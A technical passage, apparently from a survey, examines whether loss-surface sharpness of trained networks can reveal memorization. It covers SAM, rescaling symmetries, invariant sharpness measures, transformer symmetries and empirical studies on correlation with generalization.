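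In a space with many dimensions, tiny differences in width produce enormous differences in volume. If one region is 1% narrower than another in each of a million directions, its volume is smaller by a factor of about 10^4365. But its curvature is only about 2% higher, so the same noise does only about 2% more damage. Volume could therefore explain why training avoids bad minima even if a noise test could barely distinguish them from good ones.

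Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Foret, Kleiner and colleagues introduced, uses sharpness as a training objective. It lowers the worst loss within a radius ρ of the current weights. Finding that worst point exactly would be too expensive, so SAM takes one step of length ρ in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It computes the gradient there, returns to the original weights and applies that gradient to them:

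$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla L\!\left(\theta+\rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}\right)$$

The learning rate is η. Each update needs two gradients, so SAM costs about twice as much per step as ordinary training.

### Two settings of the same network

Dinh and colleagues raised the main objection to these measures. It applies to any network with ReLU units, and a network with two weights is enough to show it:

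$$f(x)=w_2\cdot\mathrm{relu}(w_1x)$$

For one training example, x = 1 with target y = 1, the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². The weights (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both fit this example perfectly. They also give the same output for every other input, because they differ only by the ReLU rescaling described earlier. Any difference in sharpness between them therefore has nothing to do with memorization or generalization.

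At any setting where w₁w₂ = 1, the Hessian is

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}w_2^2&1\\1&w_1^2\end{pmatrix}$$

One eigenvalue is zero because the loss does not change along the curve w₁w₂ = 1. The other equals the trace, w₁² + w₂², which is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). The noise formula predicts that weight noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 raises the expected loss by about 0.0001 at the first setting and 0.005 at the second. An auditor would therefore find the second network about fifty times more fragile than the first, although the two behave identically.

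Worst-case sharpness fails in the same way. A change of length 0.1 moves the weights from (10, 0.1) to (10, 0), where the network outputs zero for every input and the loss is 0.5. From (1, 1), the worst change of that length raises the loss to only about 0.011.

Dinh and colleagues prove this for ReLU networks in general. For any minimum with a nonzero Hessian, some rescaling leaves the network's function unchanged but makes the Hessian's top eigenvalue arbitrarily large, and the trace grows with it. In deep networks, rescaling can enlarge many eigenvalues at once, so counting the large eigenvalues does not solve the problem. Dinh and colleagues could not construct a similar failure for a second version of Keskar and colleagues' measure, which searches only a random subset of directions.

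The volume of the low-loss region fails as a measure of sharpness for a different reason. In such a network, it is infinite around every minimum where neither layer is all zeros, because the region extends along the endless curve of rescaled copies. Comparing volumes requires limiting the size of the weights or counting all the copies as one.

Normalization layers create a simpler version of the problem. Dividing the weights just before a batch normalization step by ten leaves the network's outputs unchanged but makes those weights' entries in the Hessian a hundred times larger. Weight decay, a common training setting that keeps weights small, can therefore make a network look sharper without changing its outputs.

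Dinh and colleagues also consider changes of coordinates that are not simple rescalings. For example, a developer could store the cube root of each weight and cube it before use. At a minimum of the loss, this would multiply the curvature by 9 for a weight of 1, and by less than a thousandth for a weight of 0.001. This matters less to an auditor who knows the format of the weights, but it shows that sharpness has meaning only in a specified set of coordinates.

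### Does training produce such settings?

One reply is that ordinary training would not reach (10, 0.1). In the two-weight network, very small gradient steps leave w₁² − w₂² unchanged, because w₁ times its gradient always equals w₂ times its gradient. A network that starts with two weights of similar size therefore ends near (1, 1). *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys such conserved quantities and the symmetries behind them. The reply is reasonable for networks that start and train in the same way. Dinh and colleagues also acknowledge that minima that generalize well have tended to be flatter.

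An auditor often has to compare models from developers who chose different starting weights, optimizers and amounts of weight decay. Software that prepares a model for use may also merge normalization layers into neighboring weights, which rescales them. A developer who knew the auditor would measure plain sharpness could rescale the finished model to pass.

SAM can also change the balance between layers. Suppose the two-weight network is near (10, 0.1), just above the curve w₁w₂ = 1, and ρ is 0.05. SAM computes its gradient at about (10.0005, 0.15) and gets about (0.075, 5). Just below the curve, it computes the gradient at about (9.9995, 0.05) and gets about (−0.025, −5). As training crosses the curve back and forth, the changes to w₂ cancel, but the changes to w₁ leave a small net decrease, so the network slowly drifts toward (1, 1). Part of the flatness SAM produces can therefore come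 from rebalancing the weights without changing the function.

### Noise in proportion to each weight

The simplest repair is to make the noise on each weight proportional to that weight. The disturbed weights are then w₁(1 + σε₁) and w₂(1 + σε₂). Their product depends only on w₁w₂, so the scale cancels. With σ at 0.01, the expected loss rises by about 0.0001 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). For a general network, the rise is

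$$D_{\mathrm{prop}}(\sigma)\approx\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i\theta_i^2H_{ii}$$

Multiplying a weight θ by ten makes θ² a hundred times larger and the weight's diagonal entry in the Hessian a hundred times smaller, provided other weights are adjusted to keep the network's function the same.

Measuring error relative to each weight's size also answers the objection to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's precision argument. Suppose only one weight is wrong and the loss must stay below 0.00005. At (1, 1), either weight can be off by up to 0.01. At (10, 0.1), w₁ can be off by up to 0.1 and w₂ by up to 0.001. The permitted error is 1% in every case, so the weights need the same number of significant figures.

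Adaptive sharpness is the worst-case version. Da Silva and colleagues credit it to Kwon and colleagues (2021) and write it as

$$S_{\mathrm{adapt}}(\rho)=\max_{\|\delta\odot|\theta|^{-1}\|\le\rho}\,[L(\theta+\delta)-L(\theta)]$$

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so the constraint limits each weight's change relative to its size. Adaptive sharpness is unaffected by the rescaling of neurons and layers, or by the arbitrary scale of weights before a normalization layer. Weights that are exactly zero never move, so the measure does not include any damage that changing them would do.

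### The Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness

The Fisher–Rao norm, which Liang, Poggio and colleagues (2019) proposed as a measure of a network's complexity, uses the Fisher information, written as a matrix F, in place of the Hessian:

$$\|\theta\|_{\mathrm{FR}}^2=\theta^{\top}F(\theta)\,\theta$$

For squared error, F is the average over the data of ∇f∇fᵀ, where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. In the two-weight network, the norm is therefore (w₁w₂ + w₂w₁)², which equals 4 at both settings. Any linear change of the weights that preserves the function also preserves the norm, because the gradient of the output changes inversely to the weights.

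Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2021), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, built a measure for a single layer. If w_s is the row of weights leading into neuron s of that layer, and H_{s,s′} is the part of the Hessian for rows s and s′, then relative flatness is

$$\kappa=\sum_{s,s'}\langle w_s,w_{s'}\rangle\,\mathrm{tr}(H_{s,s'})$$

Despite the measure's name, a larger value means a sharper loss. In the two-weight network, either layer gives w₁²w₂², which is 1 at both settings. Rescaling whole layers doesn't change the measure, and neither does most rescaling of single neurons. It does change when the neurons that feed the chosen layer are rescaled individually, because the formula adds up contributions from all of these inputs without adjusting for their separate scales. Dividing each input by its spread over the data before applying the formula removes this dependence.

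Petzka and colleagues also explain why flatness might affect generalization. If a layer computes wφ from features φ, changing its weights from w to w + wA has the same effect as changing the features from φ to φ + Aφ. A small rise in loss under this weight change therefore means that the network still gives the training label when the features move slightly. This helps on new data if nearby points in feature space have the same label and the training examples represent the data well. In synthetic experiments where labels were not constant among nearby points, relative flatness and generalization were unrelated.

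Memorized wrong labels violate that condition. If a training photograph of a cat is labeled "truck" and the network is flat around it, the network will also classify similar cats as trucks. A sharp response confined to that photograph would cause fewer of these errors.

### The symmetries of transformers

A transformer's weights can change in more ways than rescaling without changing its function. An attention head, which lets the model combine information from different tokens, compares tokens using query weights Q and key weights K. The comparison depends only on the product QKᵀ, so for any invertible matrix A, the weights QA⁻¹ and KAᵀ give the same comparison. This change can mix the head's internal coordinates, and rescaling each coordinate is the special case where A is diagonal. The weights that produce a head's values and the weights that read them out can be changed in the same way.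 Da Silva and colleagues calculate that, in a single attention layer with one full-sized head, these symmetries make half of the weights redundant.

Making the noise proportional to each weight does not remove the effect of mixing weights. Consider two query weights and two key weights that compute q₁k₁ + q₂k₂, with a target of 1 and a squared loss with the factor ½. Setting both q and k to (1, 0) gives the right answer, as does setting both to about (0.71, 0.71), a 45-degree rotation of the first pair. With σ at 0.01, proportional noise raises the expected loss by about 0.0001 in the first case and 0.00005 in the second, so it corrects for rescaling but not for rotation. Plain noise raises the loss by about the same amount in both cases, because rotation does not change the length of a vector, but its effect still depends on rescaling. Other invertible matrices can change the loss increase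 under both kinds of noise.

Geodesic sharpness, which da Silva and colleagues propose, measures only changes that move the network to a different function. In the two-weight example, raising one weight by 1% and lowering the other by 1% leaves the product almost unchanged, so the measure discards that direction. It keeps the direction in which both weights change by the same percentage. For an attention head, one of their two ways to measure the size of a change is

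$$\|\delta\|^2=\mathrm{tr}\!\left[(Q^{\top}Q)^{-1}\delta_Q^{\top}\delta_Q+(K^{\top}K)^{-1}\delta_K^{\top}\delta_K\right]$$

For single numbers this is the sum of the squared relative changes, and for matrices it also cancels any mixing by A. The measure is then the largest rise in loss along geodesics, the curves that replace straight lines under this definition of distance. Da Silva and colleagues had to approximate these curves for attention, and used adaptive sharpness for layers with only the simpler symmetries.

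| Measure | Rescaling neurons or layers | Scale before normalization | Mixing inside attention heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain weight noise, trace, top eigenvalue | Not removed | Not removed | Rotations only |
| Proportional noise, adaptive sharpness | Removed | Removed | Not removed |
| Fisher–Rao norm | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Relative flatness | Removed, after standardizing the layer's inputs | Removed | Depends on the layer |
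| Geodesic sharpness, with adaptive sharpness elsewhere | Removed | Removed | Removed |

Even a complete list of such symmetries may not cover every pair of settings that give the same function. Zhao and colleagues describe "hidden" symmetries of ReLU networks. For example, a neuron that computes relu(ax + b) outputs zero for every input when a is 0 and b is either 0 or −1, but no rescaling or reordering turns one setting into the other. Small plain noise can activate the neuron when b is 0, but when b is −1 the neuron still outputs zero on ordinary inputs.

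### The same test for deletion, pruning and activation noise

An auditor can check any perturbation test by rescaling some of the network's neurons at random, confirming that its outputs have not changed, and repeating the measurement. The table shows the results for the two-weight network, with noise of size 0.01. The unit's output has no variance over a single example, so the scaled activation noise here is proportional to the output itself.

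| Disturbance | Rise in loss at (1, 1) | Rise in loss at (10, 0.1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain weight noise | 0.0001 | 0.005 |
| Proportional weight noise | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Fixed-size noise on the hidden unit | 0.00005 | 0.0000005 |
| Noise scaled to the hidden unit's output | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| Setting the hidden unit to zero | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Fixed-size activation noise makes (10, 0.1) look a hundred times more robust, while plain weight noise makes it look fifty times more fragile. Rescaling does not change the results of the deletion experiments or variance-scaled noise of Morcos and colleagues, so the rescaling objection does not undermine their findings. Fixing a unit at its average output also gives the same result after rescaling, because the average changes with the unit's scale.

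Deleting a whole attention head from a transformer has the same effect however the head's coordinates are mixed, but the effect of deleting a single coordinate inside the head depends on the mixing. When q and k are both (1, 0), deleting the first coordinate removes their entire dot product, and deleting the second changes nothing. After the rotation, deleting either coordinate removes half of the dot product.

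Magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights first, can fail when it compares weights across neurons. Suppose one neuron has incoming and outgoing weights (0.5, 0.5) and contributes 0.25 to the output, and a second has weights (1, 1) and contributes 1. Removing the smallest weight disables the first neuron. Rescaling the second neuron's weights to (10, 0.1) leaves its contribution at 1 but makes its outgoing weight the smallest in the network, so pruning removes the larger contribution instead. Comparing weights only within a layer protects against rescaling whole layers, but not against rescaling single neurons.

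Pruning by estimated damage avoids the rescaling problem. At a minimum of the loss, setting weight i to zero raises the loss by about ½θᵢ²H_{ii}, and the damage from proportional noise is a sum of these same terms. For quantization, the effect of rescaling depends on the number format. Rounding every weight to the nearest 0.25 leaves (1, 1) unchanged and turns (10, 0.1) into (10, 0), but a format that keeps a fixed number of significant figures affects both settings about equally.

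### Invariance without a signal for memorization

Rescaling a trained network's weights cannot change what the network learned from its training data. An audit measure that changes under rescaling therefore depends on something irrelevant, contrary to premise 3. But a measure that stays the same may still be insensitive to memorization, and some measures stay the same because they discard nearly all information about the network.

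The Fisher–Rao norm is an example. In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling all the weights in each of its k layers multiplies the output by 2ᵏ. As a result, the norm for squared error is k² times the average squared output. Suppose two such networks with k layers fit the same training labels exactly, one by a general rule and the other by memorizing every example. Their outputs on the training inputs are identical, so their norms measured on those inputs are identical too. An auditor who has only training data could not use the norm to tell which network memorized.

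Invariance also doesn't determine how to measure the size of a weight change. Da Silva and colleagues note that several definitions are invariant under the same symmetries, and they tried two. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) bases its definition of distance on the network's outputs on a finite sample. Using outputs can make sharpness useless as a test for memorization, though it seems a natural way to avoid an arbitrary choice. Suppose the size r of a weight change is the root-mean-square change it causes in the outputs on the training data. At a perfect fit with squared loss, every small change of size r then raises the loss by ½r² in any network, so the worst-case increase is invariant but is the same whether or not the network memorized.

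More informative measures still describe the network only near the training examples. Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, defines flatness as the trace of the Hessian after removing the symmetries. Miyagawa proves that if a network fits its data perfectly under squared loss and its first layer meets some conditions, a small trace limits how fast the output changes as the input moves away from a training example. This seems relevant to memorization, because a network that stores an isolated wrong label must change its answer somewhere between that example and its neighbors. But the bound applies only at the training examples, so the network could give nearly constant answers around each one and change abruptly in between. Miyagawa therefore needs further assumptions about how closely the training data cover the possible inputs to reach a conclusion about new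 data.

Miyagawa also proves that the batch size B and learning rate η limit this flatness measure. If the solution is stable, meaning that small displacements from it do not grow on average from one training step to the next, the trace is at most 2B/η. In small ReLU networks, all 11 stable combinations of B and η tested satisfied the bound. The bound is the same for correct and random labels, provided the network fits them and the solution is stable. The optimizer therefore still influences the measure after the symmetries are removed, and premise 3 requires removing both influences.

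Da Silva and colleagues tested a sharpness measure designed around the symmetries of attention and found that even its relationship to generalization can change direction. Sharper models had smaller generalization gaps among the vision transformers they tested, but larger gaps among the language models. An auditor who found a high value would need to calibrate on similar models to know whether it counted for or against the model.

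Any measure that is the same for all weights producing the same function depends only on that function. Feldman's memorization score, however, depends on how the training procedure behaves with and without an example. If training with an example and training without it produced the same function, the measure would give the same result for both networks. It could still show that a network behaves as memorizing networks usually do, but experiments on networks with known training data would have to establish what that behavior is.

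## Does sharpness track generalization across trained models?

Computing memorization scores takes many training runs, so most experiments on sharpness use the generalization gap instead. Since the gap equals the average memorization score in expectation, a sharpness measure that reliably ranked networks by their gaps would also rank them by average memorization. Sharper networks tended to have larger gaps in early comparisons, but in later ones this relationship often weakened or reversed, depending on how the networks had been trained.

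### Four comparisons from 2017 to 2023

In *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017), Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared networks trained on true labels with networks trained on random ones. They found a correlation between sharpness and generalization, which Zhang, Sun and Liu describe as promising in *Rényi Sharpness* (2025). The test was easy, though, because the two groups of networks differed greatly in how much they memorized.

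Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained thousands of convolutional networks with many combinations of training settings and tested 40 measures on them. According to the summary in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues, 2026), some sharpness measures correlated well with the generalization gap. So did PAC-Bayes measures, which combine the size of the weights with the amount of random noise they tolerate. Many measures based on weight size alone were less reliable.

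Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) looked at each measure's worst cases instead of its average, and found that a measure's apparent reliability could depend strongly on the experimental conditions. Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) tested modern architectures and fine-tuned models, which are trained on one dataset and then further on another. Sharpness did not correlate strongly with generalization in these models.

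### How a good average can hide reversals

These studies mostly report rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the networks. Kendall's coefficient takes every pair of networks and checks whether the sharper one also has the larger gap:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs that agree}-\text{pairs that disagree}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means they are opposite.

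Suppose an experimenter trains nine networks, using three batch sizes and three amounts of weight decay, and gets these invented results:

| | Low weight decay | Medium | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small batch | sharpness 11, gap 9 | sharpness 12, gap 8 | sharpness 13, gap 7 |
| Medium batch | sharpness 21, gap 19 | sharpness 22, gap 18 | sharpness 23, gap 17 |
| Large batch | sharpness 31, gap 29 | sharpness 32, gap 28 | sharpness 33, gap 27 |

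Of the 36 pairs, sharpness correctly predicts which network generalizes better in the 27 that differ in batch size and incorrectly in the 9 that differ only in weight decay. Kendall's coefficient is therefore (27 − 9)/36 = 0.5, which looks like moderate support for sharpness even though an auditor using it to compare two networks that differ only in weight decay would pick the wrong one every time. Statisticians call this kind of reversal between a whole population and its subgroups Simpson's paradox.

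Jiang and colleagues introduced a granulated coefficient to reduce the problem. It computes τ separately for each group of networks that differ in only one setting and averages the results. In the example, the three columns give 1 and the three rows give −1, so the average is 0. This is less misleading than 0.5, but it still hides two perfect and opposite relationships. Nakai and colleagues therefore also report the sign error, the share of comparisons that disagree, separately for each pair of settings. In the example, it would be 0 for every change of batch size and 1 for every change of weight decay.

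### Sharper networks that generalize better

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, tested whether regularization, meaning methods that discourage overfitting, makes networks flatter. For each of ten random seeds, they trained networks with and without regularization, using the same starting weights and data order. The methods they used were weight decay, SAM and data augmentation, which randomly rotates and crops the training images. They measured sharpness with the Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness, which are both higher for sharper networks and do not change when layers are rescaled.

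The table gives their averages for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Test accuracy | Generalization gap | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No regularization | 72.0% | 28.1 points | 0.032 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 27.9 points | 0.065 | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 20.6 points | 0.107 | 75 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 19.8 points | 0.127 | 89 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 10.4 points | 3.94 | 2,903 |
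| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 6.9 points | 5.57 | 4,971 |

Both sharpness measures rank the six conditions in exactly the reverse order of the generalization gap (Kendall's coefficient is −1 for each). The sharper networks were also more accurate on corrupted images. Even SAM, which developers use to find flat minima, made the networks sharper by both measures. Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that SAM protects against particular harmful directions near the current weights without lowering sharpness overall.

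The pattern has exceptions. With a very small SAM radius, the network was slightly flatter and slightly more accurate than the unregularized one. With the largest radius, it was far sharper and only 62.9% accurate. On TinyImageNet, a larger set of small photographs, SAM alone improved accuracy and slightly lowered the Fisher–Rao norm. Mason-Williams and colleagues therefore conclude that no level of sharpness is best for every network and task.

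#### Confidence lowers sharpness

Part of the difference may come from how closely each network fit its training data. If a network chooses between two classes and gives the correct one a probability p, the loss is −ln p, and its curvature with respect to the network's output score is p(1 − p). This curvature is 0.09 when p is 0.9 and about 0.0001 when p is 0.9999. A network that becomes very confident on its training examples can therefore become much flatter without changing any of its answers.

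The networks in the table fit the training data to different degrees. Adding the gap to the test accuracy shows that the networks trained with augmentation alone misclassified about 1% of the training images, and those trained with augmentation and SAM about 2.3%. Each misclassified image had a loss of at least 0.69, because the network gave the correct class a probability below one half. The average training loss in both groups was therefore at least 0.007, compared with about 0.0001 for the unregularized networks. The unregularized networks may look flat mostly because they gave the correct class a probability close to 1 for every training image.

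If a network keeps training on labels it has memorized, its confidence in them rises and the loss around them flattens, which makes the memorization harder for an auditor to detect from sharpness. Sharpness measures that are unaffected by rescaling the weights do not correct for this, because greater confidence is a real change in the function the network computes.

#### Narrow boundaries and random labels

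Mason-Williams and colleagues also raised sharpness without memorization. They trained small networks to tell apart points on two concentric circles, and enlarged the inner circle in steps so that the boundary between the classes had to fit into a narrower space. Every network classified all the training and test points correctly, but both measures rose as the circles moved closer together. This contradicts premise 4, that nothing except memorization produces the same fragility.

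Randomizing the labels of the same points made the networks much sharper still, by orders of magnitude when measured by relative flatness. This is expected if sharpness signals memorization. However, the networks with random labels trained for 20,000 passes through the data and the others for only 300, so memorization may not account for the whole difference.

On CIFAR-10, relative flatness and the Fisher–Rao norm gave conflicting results. Networks trained on fully random labels had a relative flatness of 47, close to the 34 of networks trained on correct labels. This was about a hundredth of the value for the best network in the table, but their Fisher–Rao norm of 283 was about fifty times that network's. An auditor would therefore rank a network that memorized everything as much flatter or much sharper than the best network, depending on the measure.

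Another, simpler explanation for the high Fisher–Rao norm is that Mason-Williams and colleagues measured sharpness on the original labels, most of which these networks got wrong. The weights were not at a minimum of the loss on those labels, so its gradients were large. An auditor with only the corrupted labels would measure a loss that training had reduced almost to zero, and could get a very different norm.

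### A negative relationship in GPT-2

Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, looked for a relationship between sharpness and generalization in GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. They trained it from scratch on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They tried 25 combinations of learning rate and batch size for two versions of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights from small random batches. For AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, they tried 36 combinations of learning rate, batch size and weight decay.

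Under AdamW, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian had a strong negative correlation with the difference between training and test loss, so the models that looked flattest tended to have the largest gaps. One possible reason is that some settings made the models more confident, which would lower both the training loss and the curvature. If the test loss stayed high, the gap would widen. Da Silva and colleagues found the opposite relationship among language models, but they used a different measure and different models.

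Tuci and colleagues propose a replacement that uses the whole Hessian. If the weights are slightly displaced in a direction with curvature h, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the displacement by |1 − ηh|. The logarithm of this factor is positive if the displacement grows and negative if it shrinks. Their *sharpness dimension* is the number of these logarithms, averaged over batches, that can be added from the largest down before the total would fall below zero, plus a fraction for the next one. If the averaged logarithms are 0.3, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.5, the first three add up to 0.2. Adding the fourth would make the total negative, so it contributes only 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the dimension is 3.4.

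Versions of the sharpness dimension had the most consistent positive correlations with the generalization gap across the three optimizers. The measure is based on the idea that when the learning rate is large, the weights keep moving around a region instead of settling at a point, and that the dimension of this region limits the gap. An auditor would need to estimate all the eigenvalues and know the learning rate used in training. That learning rate affects the result and cannot be determined from the weights alone.

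### Changing the optimizer or learning rate

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, examined how much measures of generalization change when test error hardly does. Their most dramatic example is the path norm, which multiplies the squared weights along every route from input to output and adds up the results. The path norm is based on weight size rather than sharpness, but it is a strong candidate among measures of that kind, and rescaling neurons does not change it.

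When ResNet-50 was trained with SGD on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, its path norm started near 100,000 and declined steadily as the training set grew. With the Adam optimizer at the same learning rate, the path norm was near 0.1 and neither rose nor fell consistently. When Adam's learning rate was lowered from 0.01 to 0.001, the path norm started above 100,000 and fell by four orders of magnitude as the training set grew. This change also reversed how the path norm responded to corrupted labels.

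Measures of noise tolerance were steadier, though still far from constant. Zhang and Louis trained three architectures on two image datasets with seven learning rates, two optimizers and two stopping rules. They then calculated the typical ratio between the scores of two networks whose test errors were within one percentage point.

| Measure | Typical ratio between networks with similar test error |
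| --- | --- |
| Number of weights | 1.0 |
| Noise tolerance, with noise scaled to the weights | 1.3 |
| Noise tolerance, with plain noise | 1.5 |
| PAC-Bayes measure (plain noise tolerance and weight size) | 1.7 |
| Path norm | 2.9 |

Damage from small noise grows with the square of the noise's size, so a 1.5-fold difference in tolerated noise corresponds to about a 2.3-fold difference in the trace of the Hessian. All these networks had fitted their training data almost perfectly, so those with similar test error also had similar gaps between training and test error and, in expectation, similar average memorization. The variation therefore came mostly from something other than memorization, contrary to premise 3. Scaling the noise to the weights reduced the variation but did not remove it.

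Zhang and Louis also study networks with normalization layers. They prove that suitably increasing the learning rate during training, while adjusting weight decay to match, makes the weights grow ever larger but yields the same function at every step as a fixed learning rate. When they trained such networks on handwritten digits, test error barely moved while the path norm and PAC-Bayes measures grew by many orders of magnitude. A training schedule can therefore produce the kind of rescaling that Dinh and colleagues constructed by hand.

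One objection is that a good measure should respond to the optimizer, because different optimizers lead to different functions. Zhang and Louis agree that it should respond when the predictions change, but argue that it should stay the same when they do not. Stability alone is a low standard, since the number of weights meets it perfectly without measuring what a network memorized.

### Results in favor of sharpness

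Zhang and colleagues argue that the usual measures discard too much of the Hessian. Rényi sharpness, their alternative, measures how unevenly curvature is distributed over directions. For one layer of the network, it divides each eigenvalue λᵢ by the sum of all of them to get a share pᵢ, and then computes

$$-H_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\sum_i p_i^{\alpha}$$

The parameter α, which can be any positive number except 1, controls how much the largest shares count. With α = 2, four equal eigenvalues give −1.39, while eigenvalues of 97, 1, 1 and 1 give −0.06, and the higher value counts as sharper. Zhang and colleagues report a strong and consistent correlation between the measure and generalization in various settings. They also prove two bounds, both containing the measure, on the loss on new data.

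This is good evidence that the shape of the loss around the weights carries information about generalization. It gives less support to a weight-noise test, because that test measures total curvature, which Rényi sharpness does not depend on. Multiplying every eigenvalue by 100 multiplies the increase in loss from small random noise by 100 but leaves Rényi sharpness unchanged. This invariance makes Rényi sharpness immune to the rescaling of layers.

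Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, derive a mathematical connection between sharpness and generalization. They consider functions of a string of bits that are sums of parity checks, each of which tests whether the number of ones in certain positions is even. They construct a transformer that computes such a function and show that the trace of its Hessian, a measure of sharpness, grows at most in proportion to ωD³, where ω is the number of checks and D the number of bits in each. They assume that training finds a solution that fits the training data perfectly, with weights no larger and a loss no sharper than in their construction. With enough training examples, such a solution must have a low average loss on new data when noise is added to its weights.

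Lintilhac and Shaikh evaluated the bound for ten checks of two bits each on 20-bit strings. When they measured one of its terms empirically, the bound became informative at 8,192 training examples. The fully mathematical version would need about two billion. The assumption about training looks plausible, since their trained transformers had weight norms and sharpness about a hundred times lower than the construction's.

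Under the theorem's assumptions, an auditor can infer good generalization from a flat solution with small weights, but the theorem does not let them infer memorization from sharpness. Using checks on four bits instead of two raises the limit on the construction's sharpness eightfold, even though the function is still an exact rule. A network could therefore be sharp because its rule is complicated.

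The benchmark by Nakai and colleagues provides the broadest practical support. They trained three convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10 under many settings and calculated sharpness and other measures from the original images only. They then tested how well each measure identified the networks whose accuracy fell least from the training images to corrupted or perturbed ones. Several sharpness measures were among the best individual predictors, but how well they worked depended on the architecture and the kind of corruption. No family of measures was reliable in every case.

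Their main selection test included only networks with a training loss of at most 0.01. This removes some of the differences in fit that could distort sharpness, and may be one reason the results were better. The generalization gap is also a flawed target, because a network can have a small gap by doing badly on both training and test images. The network that Mason-Williams and colleagues trained with the largest SAM radius had a gap of only 1.6 points, but it classified only 64.5% of its training images correctly.

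### Longer training makes models more fragile

Longer training can make a language model more sensitive to weight noise even as it improves. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 15 million to 90 million weights on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens of web text. They lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run so that models with different amounts of training would end at the same rate.

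They then added Gaussian noise to the weights, scaled to the spread of each weight's starting distribution. They measured damage by the rise in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. For noise of a given size, the damage grew steadily with the number of training tokens, while perplexity without noise kept falling. As a result, the noisy models' perplexity followed a U-shaped curve, first falling and then rising with more training. Larger noise made the rise begin earlier.

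Measuring perplexity rather than loss does not explain this result. If the base perplexity is P and noise raises the loss by D, perplexity rises by P(eᴰ − 1). Since P was falling, this rise could only get larger if D grew. Changes in the scale of the weights may explain some of the result, because the noise did not adjust to them during training.

Ordinary fine-tuning had a similar effect in these small models, and Springer and colleagues found signs of the problem in a larger one, OLMo-1B. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They did not see this in the 7-billion-weight OLMo models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

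Longer training may also increase memorization, and perplexity on general web text doesn't measure how many passages a model has retained. But an auditor comparing two of these models would find the one trained longer more fragile, even though it predicted text better. To attribute the extra fragility to memorization, the auditor would have to show that both models were trained for equally long or correct for the difference.

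The optimizer also affects whether sharpness tracks generalization. Zhang and Louis found that after image classifiers had fitted all their training data, PAC-Bayes measures kept rising under Adam but stayed level under SGD. Test error changed little with either optimizer.

### Interpreting one model on its own

The task also affects sharpness. In the two-weight network used earlier, the flattest exact solution for a target of 1 is (1, 1), where the trace of the Hessian is 2. For a target of 4, the flattest exact solution is (2, 2), where the trace is 8, even though neither network memorized more than the other.

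In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) generalize this to linear networks with many layers, trained on noisy labels. They separate the final sharpness into the minimum needed to fit the data and an additional amount that comes from training on random batches. This additional amount is zero if the label noise is equally strong in every output, and can be arbitrarily large if the noise is uneven. They also saw the same tendency in nonlinear networks, including transformers. An auditor would therefore need to know how unevenly the label noise was spread across the outputs to predict how sharp a network should be.

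Zhang and Louis's experiments with corrupted labels show that a single value of a PAC-Bayes measure can mislead an auditor. They trained ResNet-50 on 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images grouped into two classes, and increased the share of wrong labels. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.01, the measure rose from about 3.6 to 4.7, as it should if it tracks generalization. With Adam at 0.001, it stayed around 8, falling slightly and then rising again. With SGD at 0.01, it stayed between 12 and 13. A network trained on clean labels with SGD therefore scored far higher than one trained on heavily corrupted labels with Adam.

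The same measure also took nearly identical values on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, although test error differed clearly between them. Zhang and Louis found that a different PAC-Bayes bound tracked both dataset difficulty and label corruption. This bound estimates how likely a network of a given design is to fit the training labels if its weights are random. But it doesn't use the trained weights, so it has the same value for every network of that design trained on the same data.

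Without comparison models, a sharpness value is not evidence of whether a model memorized its training data. The matched models required by premises 3 and 4 must share the model's architecture, data source, optimizer, learning rate, regularization and length of training, and the auditor must know how much some of them memorized. Producing such models requires the developer's data and training code, and someone who had those could set aside clean test data and measure generalization directly. Earlier checkpoints of the same model are easier to obtain and match it in almost every respect, but they were trained for less time, and longer training by itself made Springer and colleagues' models more fragile.

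## Compression bounds and what they prove

A sharpness value means little without other models to compare it with, but a compression theorem applies to a single network. If a trained network takes few enough bits to describe, its error on new data from the same source is very likely to be close to its training error. A network that tolerates noise in its weights takes fewer bits to describe, so noise tolerance can lead to a guarantee about generalization.

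### Counting bits

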